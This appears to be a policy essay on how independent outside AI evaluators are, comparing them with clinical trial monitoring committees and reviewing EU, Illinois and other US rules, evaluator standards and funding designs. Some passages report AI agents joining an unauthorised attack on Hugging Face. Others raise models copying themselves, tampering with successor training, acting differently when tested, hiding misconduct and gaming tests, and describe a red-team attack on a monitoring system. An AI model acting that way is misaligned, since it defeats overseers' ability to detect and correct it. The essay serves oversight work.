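OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as a beginning, and Transluce's work with OpenAI offers an early way to check whether access will deepen. Transluce's pilot should finish in mid-January 2027, and the two organizations plan to follow it early that year with a more complete assessment based on broader access, though they have not yet settled the details. If the second agreement lets Transluce publish results about internal models and interview employees freely, OpenAI will have moved much closer to what Altman promised.

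## Audits required by law and testing by public institutes

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily, and either company could narrow the terms or end the arrangement. A law can make such access mandatory. By December 2026, both the European Union and Illinois had included outside evaluators in their rules for frontier developers, although the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Both let the developer choose its evaluator. Governments have also set up publicly funded institutes to test models, but these usually need the developer's permission to access a model before its release.

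### The EU code of practice

The EU's *AI Act* places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

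Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A developer can skip these tests if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model whose risks the developer has already assessed. It can also skip them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

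Both exceptions depend heavily on the developer's own judgement. The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, but the developer will usually show that two models are similar with its own tests, which an outside evaluator is supposed to check. The exception for failed searches allows for the shortage of organisations that can do this work. But a developer that offers poor terms may also find that nobody accepts, as when Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The code limits this by requiring developers to give evaluators adequate time and access.

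Fortune (2026) reported in January that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. Appendix 3.5 is narrower because it covers tests of models but not a company's security or decision-making. The developer appoints the evaluators, and the appendix creates no separate fund to pay them.

The code also doesn't specify how independent an evaluator has to be. In June 2026, nearly a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, began asking experts what the requirements should be. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop for mid-July on the independence and qualifications of evaluators that developers hire. The office favoured applicants who had run high-quality evaluations or written prominent papers on the subject, so evaluators again helped shape the rules. Until the office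 settles the criteria, it is unclear whether a firm with commercial ties like Accenture's would count as independent.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to give them access. This access can be through an API, the interface that lets software send questions to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

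Draft rules from early 2026 were more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, they covered model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Under that wording, the Commission could demand the employee-like access that Altman promised in September.

The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is the closest equivalent in AI to the FDA's clinical hold. But the FDA can prevent a trial from starting, whereas a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using the model.

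An evaluator that a developer hires under the code has none of these powers. Its report can lead to a restriction only if the AI Office persuades the Commission to act on it.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, a duty that the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment".

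The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it may not cover a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic. Because the act allows the audit fee, a company could argue that it also allows other ordinary business between the two. The act has no rotation rule or cooling-off period like those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a developer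 can replace its auditor after a critical report.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The act specifies what the framework must discuss, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and risks from internal use. But it largely lets the developer set those thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could follow it fully and pass the audit.

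The auditor does not have to test any models. It needs experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so a large accounting or consulting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. This would ease the shortage of evaluators, but such firms might check the paperwork well and the technical claims poorly.

Auditors have a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which protects secrets but makes complicated claims harder to check.

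Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. The act does not clearly entitle them to the full report, even on request, although it exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests. The regulators may therefore know little more than the public unless the developer volunteers the rest or they obtain it by other legal means.

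An unfavorable audit will probably hurt a developer mainly through bad publicity, because nobody can block a release over it and the fines are small relative to revenue. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

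A developer could also easily release several models between yearly audits. Anthropic released at least three Claude models in the six months to February 2026. This matters less for reviewing how a company makes decisions, which changes more slowly than its models, but it means the audit cannot replace testing before each release.

### California and other states

Most American proposals instead concern who may call themselves an evaluator. They often use the term independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a private body that the government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures as of October 2026:

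| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Organisations can apply for state designation as an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Passed in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs, which companies can choose to use |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
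| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | A voluntary licence that the state can revoke if an IVO loses its independence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year by federally licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Compulsory assessments of the largest developers every six months |

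To become a designated evaluator under California's SB 813, an organisation must convince the state's Government Operations Agency of its expertise, independence and methods. This gives a public agency a say in who counts as independent, which neither Illinois nor the EU code yet does in any detail. But SB 813 does not require any developer to use a designated evaluator. A company could ignore the system or choose the designated evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

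The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. It would help outsiders find out who audits AI systems, but being listed is not evidence that an auditor does good work.

In Connecticut, a company that passes can use its verification as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This may persuade more companies to take part than an appeal to good citizenship would, but it also makes a favourable result worth money to the company, which chooses the verifier. The state's power to choose the five IVOs and set the risk standards provides some protection against that incentive.

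Kalkar and colleagues object that these measures concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They argue that evaluators could be formally independent and still mostly answer the developers' questions, while employers, hospitals and the public learn little about the systems they use. This is a fair warning about what evaluators will study, but a developer's influence over the results is a separate problem, because an evaluator with a narrow brief can still report its findings honestly.

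### The FRONTIER AI Act and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would go further than any state law. It would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks, and CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, would develop standards for the assessments. Developers could not hire a sympathetic assessor who lacked a licence, and because the department could withdraw a licence, assessors would have a reason to consider its judgment as well as their client's.

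The FRONTIER AI Act was still a bill in autumn 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act had not even reached that stage, but one of its proposals, which concerns independence directly, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators would then have less to fear from an angry developer than the Remune researchers had from their trial's sponsor. But the protection would also cover careless evaluators, and people harmed by a model that an evaluator had wrongly cleared might have no claim against it. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could weaken or replace the Illinois audit before it has begun.

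Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This would give an evaluator's finding real consequences, but "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet. METR has struggled to measure what some models can do, and few evaluators could honestly say that a disaster was about to happen. A developer would also have more reason to influence a report that could trigger government action, so such a rule would need stronger protections for evaluators than a voluntary test does.

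The White House Accord of September 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, also calls for outside evaluators. As of December it was still voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a public promise but not a law, and no outside evaluator could use it to stop a release. The accord can still be useful if it makes outside evaluation normal, but it largely lets companies decide what counts as outside evaluation, as OpenAI did with its November agreements.

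### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

While governments work out their rules, the AI Evaluator Forum has its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a credible outside assessment. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator should at least be able to question the model freely, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the assessment's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

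SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it applies the rules. On money, it does the following:

- It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others, and says which in every public report.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It does not let any AI developer control its work, either through its organisation or through its finances.
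- It discloses other potential conflicts of interest.

These rules allow an evaluator to take a developer's money as long as it discloses the funding. SecureBio's summary does not give a limit on how much income can come from one company. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could disclose this and still fear losing the contract, although one could argue that the developer would already have financial control. Publishing each developer's share of an evaluator's income would give readers more information than a general statement that the evaluator was paid.

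SecureBio also chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. A developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions completely private and compares scores on them with scores on the other questions, to catch models trained to do well on known tests.

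These principles seem to conflict with SecureBio's place in Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio may not be breaking them, because it applies them to "model assessments" and its current work for Anthropic is a review of a risk report. But a reader of the principles could easily assume that SecureBio has more freedom than it does.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and it covers how evaluators should behave more than what developers must provide. If a developer offers three days and no useful information, the evaluator can decline, or accept and report that the access was inadequate. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard presupposes an evaluator with enough access to do an assessment. Bak-Coleman's doubts about its employment check also still matter, because the people who apply these rules mostly judge themselves.

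### The UK AI Security Institute

A public institute avoids many of these financial problems. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Taxpayers fund it, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing a fee, a future contract or a donation.

Public funding does not guarantee access to models, however. No British law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that even a government evaluator is not guaranteed enough time.

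The institute probably has a stronger bargaining position than METR. It can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, some of it secret, and a developer that refused it access would annoy a government that could pass a law. But the institute still has to bargain for access, and it cannot stop a release. The EU's AI Office is also publicly funded, but it has a legal right to access.

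Governments also have interests of their own. In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, they announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers can therefore redirect what the institute tests, and they may want investment or technology from the companies whose models it tests, though neither fact shows that anyone has softened a result.

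American policy is more openly political. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says that CAISI's work with foreign institutes aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", in line with instructions from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation criticising models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The findings may be sound, but one could reasonably ask whether an institute with those aims would be as blunt about an American company.

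The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has also refocused on the science of evaluation and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Better measurement would help everyone, but the network's new name, like the new names of the British and American institutes, leaves out the word "safety".

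### Capacity and staff

Many public institutes also lack the resources to test frontier models alone. In a collection of guidance that the UK AI Security Institute has summarised, the French institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise first work out which results would affect a decision. That is good advice, but it means some risks will not be tested.

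Joint testing only partly helps small institutes. Adan and colleagues studied the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A small institute that takes part this way is independent of the developer and can contribute real expertise, but it still depends on a richer government and may not be able to repeat a test if it doubts the result.

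Institutes recruit many of their experts from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. These experts know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, but they may also have friends there or still share its assumptions.

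Staff moves from public institutes to developers may be more worrying than moves the other way. Developers can pay far more than a government, so a tester might avoid offending a likely future employer. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators report potential conflicts of interest along with their results. Those conflicts ought to include job talks with the company being tested. Britain can also make officials wait before they take certain private jobs. A long wait would make the British institute's findings more believable, but it might also deter the specialists it most needs to hire.

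## How trial committees and AI evaluators compare

The table compares five arrangements on the six questions about independence. The accounting auditor audits a company listed in the US, and the Gujarat auditor is in the experiment's treatment group.

| Question | Trial committee | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Accounting auditor | Assigned auditor in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | Usually the sponsor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Directors on the audit committee | Researchers, at random |
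| Who pays? | The sponsor | METR, though Anthropic supplies offices, computers and model access | Not reported | The company | A central pool |
| What can it see? | Results for each arm, which the sponsor does not see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | The company's financial records | What it measures at the factory |
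| Who controls methods and conclusions? | The committee, under a charter agreed in advance | METR | Apollo, within the agreed scope | The auditor, under an oversight board's standards | The auditor, with a 20% chance of a repeat measurement |
| Who controls publication? | Advice stays confidential during the trial | METR, subject to redactions | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using conversations | The company publishes the auditor's opinion with its accounts | The report goes to the factory and the regulator |
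| What must happen after a bad finding? | The sponsor decides, but must report some safety findings to the regulator | No known obligation | No known obligation | The directors hear of it, and the SEC can act | The regulator can close the factory or cut off its utilities |

The trial committee looks less independent than the Gujarat auditor on selection and pay, and less independent than METR on pay. Its advantages are that it has information the sponsor lacks and that a regulator supports it. Adding up the rows would not produce a useful score, because a strong answer to one question can make a weak answer to another less harmful.

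### Whether developer funding is decisive

Sponsors pay the committees that monitor clinical trials, yet doctors and regulators rely on them. These committees are an obvious counterexample to the claim in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) that "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker," a simple lesson that Enron's payments to Arthur Andersen suggest. *Who Can Say No?* collects fifty older ways of checking power, from football referees to bank supervision. It includes registering a trial's aims in advance but leaves out monitoring committees.

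METR took no fee for its report on the Hugging Face attack, yet it disclosed that concern about future invitations had affected its judgement calls. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one. So whether an evaluator takes a fee does not determine whether it is independent.

People trust trial monitoring committees, but nobody seems to have measured how often a committee softens its advice to please a sponsor. Committees might therefore be somewhat biased without anyone noticing.

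Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask for more than separate funding. They say bank supervision works because the bank does not pay the supervisor, everyone knows in advance how a concern will escalate, and the supervisor can ultimately order the bank to act. A trial committee is usually paid by the trial's sponsor and always depends on others to order action. If it works well anyway, there must be another reason, and four are likely.

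A trial committee's charter is valuable mostly because the committee and the trial's sponsor agree to it before any results arrive. AI evaluators' agreements with developers cover scope, access and redactions, but no known agreement specifies a result that would delay a release. Developers set danger thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but they write and revise these knowing how their current models perform.

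Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to a charter, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. If OpenAI said before a test that its monitors catch a certain kind of sabotage, it would have trouble redefining success afterwards. Stating the claim in advance would not settle what OpenAI must do if it proved false. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

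The committee's independence has a second support: only the committee sees the unblinded data, so the sponsor depends on it. In AI, the evaluator depends on the developer. Anthropic's staff usually learn of an incident before METR does, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to look into it. This is probably the biggest difference between the two arrangements, and more money would not change it.

A blinded sponsor whose drug is killing people can honestly say that it did not know, but a developer that has seen the evidence cannot. If an evaluator records what the developer knew and when, the company will find it harder to call a disaster unforeseeable. Such a record helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and only if a court, a regulator or the public then holds the company responsible, whereas blinding protects patients during the trial.

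Committee members also have other livelihoods, so they lose little by displeasing a sponsor. Donors similarly protect the salaries of METR's staff, but much of the staff's work requires unreleased models, which developers must provide.

AI evaluation would be hard to staff with people who do it alongside another job. A trial committee can meet for a day because a separate statistician has already analysed the data, but AI evaluators generally have to produce their own evidence. This is why Anthropic's arrangement involves six METR employees rather than part-time academics.

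Finally, a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell its product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA makes companies prove safety and efficacy at a series of "approval gates", using test protocols agreed with the agency. The FDA also has statutory powers to obtain trial results and patient data. A sponsor that corrupted its monitoring committee would risk losing the approval it ran the trial to get.

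AI developers can generally sell a model without outside approval, and the decision to release it often comes down to one person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' published safety policies and found that only three provided for a board-level committee to oversee risk. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI was one of the three, and its policy lets the board reverse a decision. At other companies, an evaluator may be advising the person who most wants to launch the model, and that person may not need approval from anyone above them.

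The regulator is probably the most important of these supports when a lot of money is at stake, because it gives the sponsor a selfish reason to want a credible committee. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the raloxifene and BEST-Fluids trials also had monitoring committees, even though academic researchers ran the trials and no company's new drug depended on the result. Blinding, professional custom and ethics boards seem to be enough when the sponsor has less to lose.

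Funding matters more in AI evaluation than in medical trials, though it is not the decisive difference between AI evaluators and trial committees. A committee's fee does limited damage because the other supports for its independence reduce what a sponsor could gain by using the fee as leverage. A commercial AI evaluator has few of those supports, so the wish to be hired again may be the strongest pressure on it. Removing the fee would help, but METR's experience suggests that much of the evaluator's dependence on the developer would remain.

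### What other comparisons with medicine argue

Most published comparisons between AI and medicine use the drug regulator as their model, not the monitoring committee. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval gates during the development of a frontier model, each tied to one or two key documents. It takes its principles partly from the FDA's drug approval process and partly from how US aviation authorities certify aircraft factories. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, discusses using trial frameworks to assess AI models more rigorously. Charnock and colleagues also mention drugs, but they refer to the inspectors who visit drug factories, along with those in banks, nuclear plants and meat processing.

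There seems to be no detailed published comparison between AI evaluators and trial monitoring committees. This is a little surprising, because committees, unlike approval gates, deal with danger that appears while the work is under way.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about all such analogies because older checks operated within one country, on things that moved more slowly than frontier AI and posed risks people could describe in advance and mostly undo. The differences in speed and risk are serious, but the point about borders is weaker for monitoring committees, since the CONVINCE trial had one committee for 15 countries.

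### Where the analogy fails

A trial normally has an endpoint defined before the first patient enrols, while an AI evaluator may have to ask something as open as whether a model would ever work against its developer. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from one model to a whole system, or to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

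The best reply is that committees do more than apply endpoints. The BEST-Fluids committee has no formal stopping rules, and no stopping boundary covers a side effect that nobody predicted. Experts can still give useful advice when they must use judgement, but outsiders then have less to check it against, so they need more confidence in the experts' independence.

AI evaluations also usually lack a control group like a trial's placebo arm. For some AI risks, researchers could create one by randomly giving some volunteers an AI model and others only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with a difficult biology task. They can also compare a new model with the previous one, though that shows only whether the risk has increased.

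For misbehaviour inside a company, evaluators might borrow a method that needs no control group. The test that Yao and colleagues recommend for side effects asks how much likelier the results are at an unacceptable rate than at an acceptable one. Suppose an evaluator chose one serious violation per 10,000 agent runs as acceptable and two as unacceptable. Each violation would double the ratio, and each clean run would reduce it by about 0.01%. With the same error rates as before:

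- Five violations in the first 6,900 runs would push the ratio above 16 and signal danger.
- About 15,600 runs without a violation would bring it below 0.21, the threshold for judging the rate acceptable.

Large developers could reach those numbers quickly with AI agents, which is an advantage over trials with patients. But the calculation assumes that each run is independent. Patients in a trial do not recruit each other, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack. It is unclear whether an evaluator should count that as 700 violations or one. The test also counts only detected violations, so a model that hides its misconduct well would pass.

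The lack of an agreed measure of harm causes a similar problem. Two doctors will nearly always agree on whether a patient has died, but two evaluators may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone or made a mistake. A charter could at least settle the counting rules before the test, which would prevent people from choosing a convenient answer, but it could not make a poor measurement meaningful. METR had such a rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, and still considered the result too fragile to rely on.

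Another objection is that testing a finished product comes too late to prevent the harm AI can do long before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

This is a strong objection to pre-release testing, but it makes trial monitoring a better model. Patients can also be harmed long before a drug reaches the market, which is why committees review results during the trial. An embedded evaluator who follows internal use does something similar. The July attack shows why this monitoring matters. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

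The comparison is weaker in who bears the risk. Trial participants have agreed to take part, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. Ending a trial also limits the harm to those who have already taken the drug, but if a model copied itself outside the company, stopping the training run would not bring the copy back. This suggests that AI developers should act on weaker evidence of harm than a trial sponsor would need, although they currently face fewer obligations to act.

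An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Drugs cannot do this, and trials use blinding to limit the similar problem with patients and doctors. Evaluators can try something equivalent by making tests hard to distinguish from real work or by studying records of ordinary use. But disguising a test is much harder than giving a patient a placebo, because the model may be looking for signs of a test.

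### Six months against seven weeks

Trial committees typically meet every three to six months, but AI models change much faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index of model capability and tracks which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

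The median time between changes of the leading model was about seven weeks, so a committee that met every six months would find that the leading model had changed three or four times since its last meeting. The mean is also about seven weeks, based on 17 changes between February 2024 and early July 2026.

A new model could take the lead at any point between the committee's six-monthly meetings. If it led for seven weeks, the chance of a meeting in that time would be 7 ÷ 26, or 27%, so most models would lose the lead before the committee met.

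| Time between reviews | Example | Changes of leading model | Chance that a review falls within a seven-week lead | Rise in Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The Illinois audit | 7.4 | 13% | 14 points |
| 6 months | Slower trial committees, the FRONTIER AI Act | 3.7 | 27% | 7 points |
| 3 months | Faster trial committees, the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend | 1.9 | 54% | 3.5 points |

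The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a review every six months would miss almost that much progress. But the index measures capability, and a higher score does not always mean more danger. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent.

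These figures cover the whole industry, but Epoch's release dates show that single companies now move about as fast. The single-company pace may be the fairer comparison, because a monitoring committee follows one drug and an evaluator inside Anthropic does not have to worry about OpenAI's releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and then four models with successively higher scores by 9 June 2026, an average of one every seven weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in 161 days, with a new version about every 40 days.

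The speed of AI development also reduces what an evaluator gains by waiting. In a trial the drug stays the same, so the committee has data from more patients at each meeting and can estimate the drug's effect more precisely. This is why an O'Brien-Fleming boundary relaxes over time. Evidence about an AI model does not accumulate in the same way, because by the next meeting much of it concerns a model that the developer has replaced. An evaluator that waits six months can therefore end up with a careful report on an outdated model.

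METR's reviews show how quickly an evaluation can become outdated. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 35 days after the model's release. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 another 35 days later, so the review was available for only half the time that Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus model. Anthropic published its next risk report in August, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November. The first of these came at least 50 days after the report.

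These reviews keep some of their value when a new model appears, because much of what METR examined, such as how Anthropic gathers and interprets evidence, probably carries over. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction, suggesting periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes constantly. They also suggest that a finding expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

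Medicine also has reviews triggered by events. Klein and colleagues recommend that committees meet whenever an urgent concern arises, and that they review the data quickly during early trials that raise the dose in steps. AI development resembles these trials more than it resembles a long study of a heart drug. Each new model is a little like a higher dose, so it makes sense to review the evidence before each increase rather than on a fixed schedule.

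An independent check only works if the developer waits for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that any particular ratio of the two times is safe.

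Some useful checks are short enough to fit between releases. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is less than half the typical time between releases of leading models, but OpenAI would also need time to fix the vulnerabilities, and the evaluators to check that the fixes worked.

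## Structures that could protect independence

A pooled fund, competing licensed verifiers, compulsory insurance and a public levy would each change who hires or pays an AI evaluator. A charter like a trial committee's would specify what happens after a bad result.

### A pooled fund

Tech Policy Press published a plan in 2025 under which AI companies would pay into a common fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society groups, would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. It would also decide who qualifies as an evaluator and limit how long an evaluator could work with one company. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

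Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as data centres and chips. The plan puts this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has since risen steeply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion between them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At the proposed rate, they would contribute:

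$725 billion × 0.0005 = $362.5 million

The real contribution would be lower, because some of the $725 billion pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. If half of it went to general-purpose AI, the four companies would owe about $181 million. The calculation also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing. A fair formula would count rented computing. Otherwise, these two leading developers would pay comparatively little.

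Even $181 million a year is about two and a half times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days while investigating the Hugging Face attack. At that rate, a permanent team would use about $17 million of computing over 250 working days. The fund could afford such teams at several developers, and would probably run short of qualified people before money.

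With a pooled fund, no evaluator would need a particular developer's fee, and a company that disliked a report could not cancel the contract. But the company would still control access to its systems. The plan requires that evaluators have enough access, but a voluntary fund could not force a company to grant it, nor could the fund block a release.

Developers might also influence the fund together. The plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The fund's members might stop contributing if its evaluators kept causing delays. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what its users may post. Meta initially provided $130 million over six years through a trust it cannot revoke, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

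Companies could reduce this problem by committing several years of funding in advance, as Meta did. They could then punish the fund only slowly and publicly, which is harder than quietly dropping one evaluator.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private verifiers. AI companies opt in to verification in return for a "trusted signal" and more legal clarity. Legislators know less about AI systems than the companies building them do, and fixed rules go out of date. Supporters think competing verifiers could keep their standards current, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

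If the government can withdraw a verifier's licence, the verifier has something to lose besides its client. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and would control its access unless the licensing law prevented this. A verifier could refuse to certify a model, but this would stop the model's release only if the law required a certificate first. The American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not appear to require one.

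The weakness of this design is that developers could choose the most lenient evaluator. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too. Scholl argues that the agencies behaved rationally, because they would have lost market share immediately if they had refused the business, while the penalties for leniency were years away and too small to threaten their survival.

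Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind California's new laws on AI evaluators, has raised a similar concern about the evaluators' contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for audits.

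Stronger oversight of verifiers would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. A regulator could also require developers to disclose every verifier they approached before choosing one. These measures would expose plainly bad work, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a verifier had been slightly too lenient in assessing a rare danger.

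A verifier has more room to please its client if it also defines what counts as "safe enough". Fathom considers OpenAI's proposal for federal rules weaker than Anthropic's on this point. OpenAI would have the government's testing centre, CAISI, set only the audit method, while Anthropic would have it set the safety outcomes. OpenAI would also let developers hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. Fathom is not neutral, because it campaigns for licensed verifiers, but the distinction is useful.

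### Compulsory liability insurance

A law could instead require developers to carry insurance against the harm their models cause. The insurer would commission an assessment before setting the premium, so an evaluator that overstated a model's safety would be misleading its own client, the insurer. The Institute for Law & AI prefers this to developer-paid verifiers because insurers would have their own capital at risk.

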